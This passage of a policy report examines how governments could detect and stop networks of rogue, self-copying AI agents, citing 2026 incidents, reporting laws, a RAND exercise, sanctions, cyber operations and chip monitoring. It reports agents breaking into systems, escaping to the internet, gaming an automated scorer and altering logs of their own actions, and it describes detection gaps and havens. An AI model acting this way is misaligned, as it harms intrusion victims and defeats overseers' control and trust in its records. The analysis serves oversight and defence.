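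Ball's comparison with the War on Drugs is also questionable. Drug users kept buying after prohibition, and their money kept dealers in business. A ban on ownerless agents would leave less demand unmet, because a customer who wants programming done can usually hire an agent that has an owner. If agents prefer the work that pays best, as Ball expects, some would choose crime even if they could work lawfully.

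Whether a ban would reduce crime depends on how many agents survived it and what share of those turned to crime. Suppose that under a register there would be 10,000 self-sovereign agents, of which 5 percent, or 500, would be criminal. If a ban raised the criminal share to 60 percent, there would be fewer criminal agents only if fewer than about 830 agents survived. Ball doesn't estimate either figure, and there is little evidence for an estimate because so few self-sovereign agents exist.

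If one state banned the agents but a neighbouring country registered them and let them rent servers, the ban might suppress them at home while the worldwide network kept growing. The United States could go further by ordering stablecoin issuers to freeze the wallets of known ownerless agents everywhere, but this would give the agents a reason to save in bitcoin instead.

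## Detecting a network and acting with other states

Nobody can cut off an agent network's access to its model, freeze its wallets or seize its servers until somebody notices the agents and works out what they are. The people best placed to notice mostly work for companies, and each company sees only part of the network.

| Sign | Who can see it | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to a model | The company serving the model | Anything about agents that run open weights themselves |
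| Busy AI chips and high electricity use | Cloud firm or machine owner | Whether the work is lawful |
| Traffic between machines, odd posts on public sites | Internet providers, site owners | Where the model runs |
| Payments for compute | Anyone, if they are on a public blockchain | Who controls the wallet |
| A break-in | The victim, if it notices | Which model the attacker used |

In design A, the company serving the model can read every request the agents make. Nobody can do this in designs B and C. Governments mostly depend on companies to report suspicious activity, unless their intelligence agencies happen to be watching the machines involved.

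### How long detection has taken

The incidents of 2026 give a few measured delays. The last column shows how much a network would grow during each delay if, like the copies abroad in the earlier model, each copy made a new one every ten days and lasted 25 days.

| What happened | Who found it | Delay | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July | Hugging Face | At most 5 days | 1.3 times |
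| The same break-in | OpenAI, which traced it to its own agents | 9 days | 1.7 times |
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 26 May | An OpenAI team saw it in late May, but the company began to grasp what it meant only after an alert on 19 July | 54 days until that alert | 26 times |
| A Claude model entered another organisation's systems in April | Anthropic, on 23 July | At least 84 days | Over 150 times |

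Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, noticed it before OpenAI did. A language model that the company used to sort its security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company then had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the job because the log was full of real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible.

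Neither did OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

According to CyberScoop, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic began looking for intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement, and found six relevant runs among 141,006 (Willison, 2026).

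A government would probably face longer delays than these with designs B and C. OpenAI and Anthropic had complete records of what their agents did, and METR and Redwood Research could study about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Police who seized one rented server would have records only of the copies that had run on it.

Those records might also be false. METR and Redwood told Forlini that OpenAI's agents could already produce the answers to their test when they attacked Hugging Face. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it, and they ran a large project to alter the logs of their own actions. They did this to deceive a scoring program, but the same skill would work against investigators.

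*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) proposes an exchange through which the major model and cloud companies would warn one another about hostile agents. This would help most with design B, because a cloud firm that found one copy could tell the others what to look for. The United States would also need people who could interpret the warnings. IAPS, the think tank that published the proposal, says the government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and no quick way to bring in outsiders.

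### Who has to report

Covino and colleagues note that no US federal law requires AI companies to report incidents involving models they use internally. California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in may not have met their thresholds. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

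Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, a developer should report a serious security breach within five days of learning of it. Such breaches include a model copying out its own weights.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they help little if staff see signs of one without recognizing them, as happened at OpenAI in late May. The deadlines apply to developers, and a developer that published its model's weights may not know about a network running them. A cloud firm in the EU must give an early warning of a significant security incident within 24 hours, but a rogue agent that pays for its servers and attacks only other people's machines may not count as an incident for the firm hosting it.

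The office that receives a report may also be unable to share it. Arnold and Llerena point out that some American state laws restrict what officials may pass on about companies' internal use of AI, even to the federal government. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows the European Commission to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Companies may never report incidents that stay within their own systems. CNAS (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood, who thinks the public cases may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

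#### When a report becomes an emergency

Officials who receive a report of an incident still have to decide how serious it is. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, level 4 includes measurable harm or strategic concealment, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

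Somani and colleagues want governments to track compute, consider requiring incident reports, and protect whistleblowers. They also want developers to rehearse how they would escalate a warning. Most of these measures would speed up the response to design A. Tracking compute would also help with design B, because officials would know which firms to call. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

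### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which RAND tested how American officials might react before they know what they are facing. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

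The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They did not think the United States could pursue both responses.

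The responses to a hostile state and to a rogue AI conflict because they require opposite approaches to information and trust. Against a hostile state, a government hides what it knows and which of its systems are damaged, and it threatens something the other government values. Threats would not deter rogue AI agents, which have no territory to lose. To stop them, the government would have to share technical evidence, including evidence of its own weaknesses, and ask foreign network operators to act on it. China would be unlikely to disconnect its data centres at Washington's request while American warships were heading for Taiwan.

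Waiting for certainty also carries risks. If wrongly confronting an innocent China were three times as harmful as wrongly cooperating with a guilty one, confrontation would make sense only if the chance of Chinese guilt was above 75 percent. But the players leaned towards more aggressive action when they feared further attacks, and a government under attack might not wait to become that confident. A state could also release agents deliberately and claim to have lost control of them.

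Smith and colleagues found that players would take some measures regardless of who was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Players also asked for secure communications that did not depend on ordinary networks, ways to counterattack the agents, and a back channel to China set up in advance. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

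The exercise is better evidence about how officials would disagree than about whether a network could be stopped. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The organisers had also decided how far the agents had spread. In the second half they told the players who was responsible, which a real government might still be unsure of after a week.

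### What one state can do abroad

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by severity. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, the middle one includes shutting down networks and denying compute, and the most extreme includes measures that would do catastrophic damage to power and industry in order to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher expects that stopping a system entrenched in many countries will require "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty", though a state has some milder options to try first.

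#### Its own firms' data centres

The US government can press Amazon, Microsoft or Google to close accounts in their foreign data centres. This could be quick in design B, because the company can do it remotely. The obstacle is foreign law, since the customer may have a contract under local law and some governments forbid companies to obey foreign orders. China, for example, can penalise firms that help carry out foreign sanctions against Chinese companies.

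A dispute in India shows how foreign customers might respond if Washington ordered American cloud companies to cut them off. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services about a week after the cutoff. A person or firm whose account was used by a rogue agent could also sue. Frequent cutoff orders would also give foreign customers a reason to leave American clouds, and Washington would then be able to reach fewer machines in the next emergency.

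#### Sanctions

Governments can sanction hosting firms that ignore requests to remove an agent. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting firm that rented servers to ransomware criminals. In July the United States sanctioned another, Aeza Group. Four months later it sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza had used to move its internet addresses out of reach of the sanctions.

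American sanctions block property and forbid dealings with the people or firms listed, so they work better against a company that hosts agents than against the agents themselves. A court may refuse to treat a program as property if nobody owns it, as the Tornado Cash ruling showed. Sanctions have little effect on a host that doesn't need dollars, American chips or Western customers. They would affect a large cloud firm in China, but the Chinese government could retaliate against American companies.

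#### Cyber operations

A state can also break into foreign machines and delete the copies itself. Governments disagree about whether this alone violates international law. France says it can violate the other country's sovereignty, while Britain does not accept that there is a specific rule against it. International law lets a state take otherwise unlawful countermeasures against a state that has wronged it, but the country where a rogue agent rents a server may have done nothing wrong. The acting state could plead necessity instead. It would have to show that the intrusion was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country.

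In 2016 the US military deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries, after officials argued fiercely about whether to warn their governments, some of them allies. American officials later found that much of the material had been restored or moved to other servers. An agent network could recover the same way unless the operation kept removing copies. The host country might also mistake the intrusion for spying or the start of an attack, and would then face the same attribution problem as the players in RAND's exercise.

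#### Force

The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against another state except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. If agents killed people on a large scale, a state might claim self-defence, but it would then have to justify bombing a country that had not sent them. The United States has argued, for example over Syria in 2014, that it may act when the host state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat, but many states reject this doctrine.

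Military force would also work badly against a distributed network. A thousand agents might run on six servers, and by the time a missile arrived they could have copied themselves to another country. A strike might make sense against one large data centre that a hostile government refused to disconnect. But if that government had nuclear weapons, the strike could start a war more dangerous than the network.

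### What other governments could add

Joint police operations have disrupted botnets that no single country could have reached, but they took a long time to prepare. Governments have several ways to work together faster.

#### Evidence

When police need records from a foreign company, they traditionally ask the government of the company's country under a mutual legal assistance treaty. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In the earlier model, a copy could make about thirty new copies in that time if nobody removed it.

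Some arrangements are faster. Since 2022, British and American authorities have been able to send certain orders for data directly to companies in each other's country. Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which do not include China or Russia, keep contact points open day and night and can ask one another to preserve data before sending a formal request.

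These arrangements would help investigators follow a network from one server to the next, but most provide records and do not remove copies of the agents. A government has little reason to refuse evidence about an agent that also threatens its own companies, but more reason if the records would expose its spying or embarrass a favoured firm.

#### Emergency contacts

Governments could use a direct line to send each other the addresses of infected servers within minutes, and each could then act within its borders under its own law. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use such links for cyber incidents. More than 100 countries have since named contacts for a United Nations directory on the security of information technology.

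A hotline between governments helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might also suspect that a warning about rogue agents was a trick to make it disconnect its own systems. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what evidence to send and how to check it. They would also need a way to confirm that a message came from officials and not from agents imitating them.

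#### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step created a procedure for dealing with a rogue agent. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended training models on the outputs of stronger American ones, which the US government regards as a main reason for China's progress.

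China seems to take AI emergencies seriously. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Both governments would lose from a network that neither could control, but each would be tempted to let the other shut down machines first, or to keep a captured copy of an agent and study its hacking skills.

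#### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026 and wants to pursue it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so a shared duty to disclose incidents could speed up detection in the places that have most of the chips.

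The compact is still only a proposal. A government could sign it and still not disclose an incident at one of its leading companies, for fear of helping competitors or inviting lawsuits. Countries outside the G20 would have no obligations under it. Disclosure also would not remove copies that had already spread.

#### Monitoring the chips

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police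 would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the monitored chips.

The coalition would ban the largest training runs and monitor medium-sized ones, but let people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on preventing training, and that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. A rogue agent using open weights in a monitored data centre could therefore look like a permitted customer. Outside those facilities, a site with 16 chips could run two eight-chip servers, and by the earlier estimate three such sites could support a thousand agents.

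Even so, the agreement would do more than the others against a network of design B that had already spread. Governments would know where most large chips were and would have inspectors there, so they could remove copies much faster once they knew what to look for. A network of design C would be harder to reach. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

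They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips, and a government that hid some could keep developing AI while its rivals paused. Under the agreement, members would respond with inspections, export controls and sanctions, and could escalate to other means of disrupting a secret project.

#### Why a state might shelter agents

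A country can undermine an agreement by staying outside it and renting servers to anyone who pays. At $384 a day each, a thousand eight-chip servers would bring in about $140 million a year. The country might also want the agents' work, or might tolerate agents that attack only its rivals, as Russia has long tolerated some cybercriminals.

One such haven could be enough to keep a network going. Suppose every other country removed copies after two days on average, but copies in the haven lasted 250 days. If each copy still made a new one every ten days, a copy in the haven would make 25 in its lifetime. If just over 3 percent of new copies landed there, the network would keep growing until it ran out of machines or money.

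Other governments could make sheltering agents less profitable by withholding chips, blocking payments or cutting the haven's network links. The haven would also put itself at risk, because the agents on its servers could attack its banks and power stations as easily as anyone else's.
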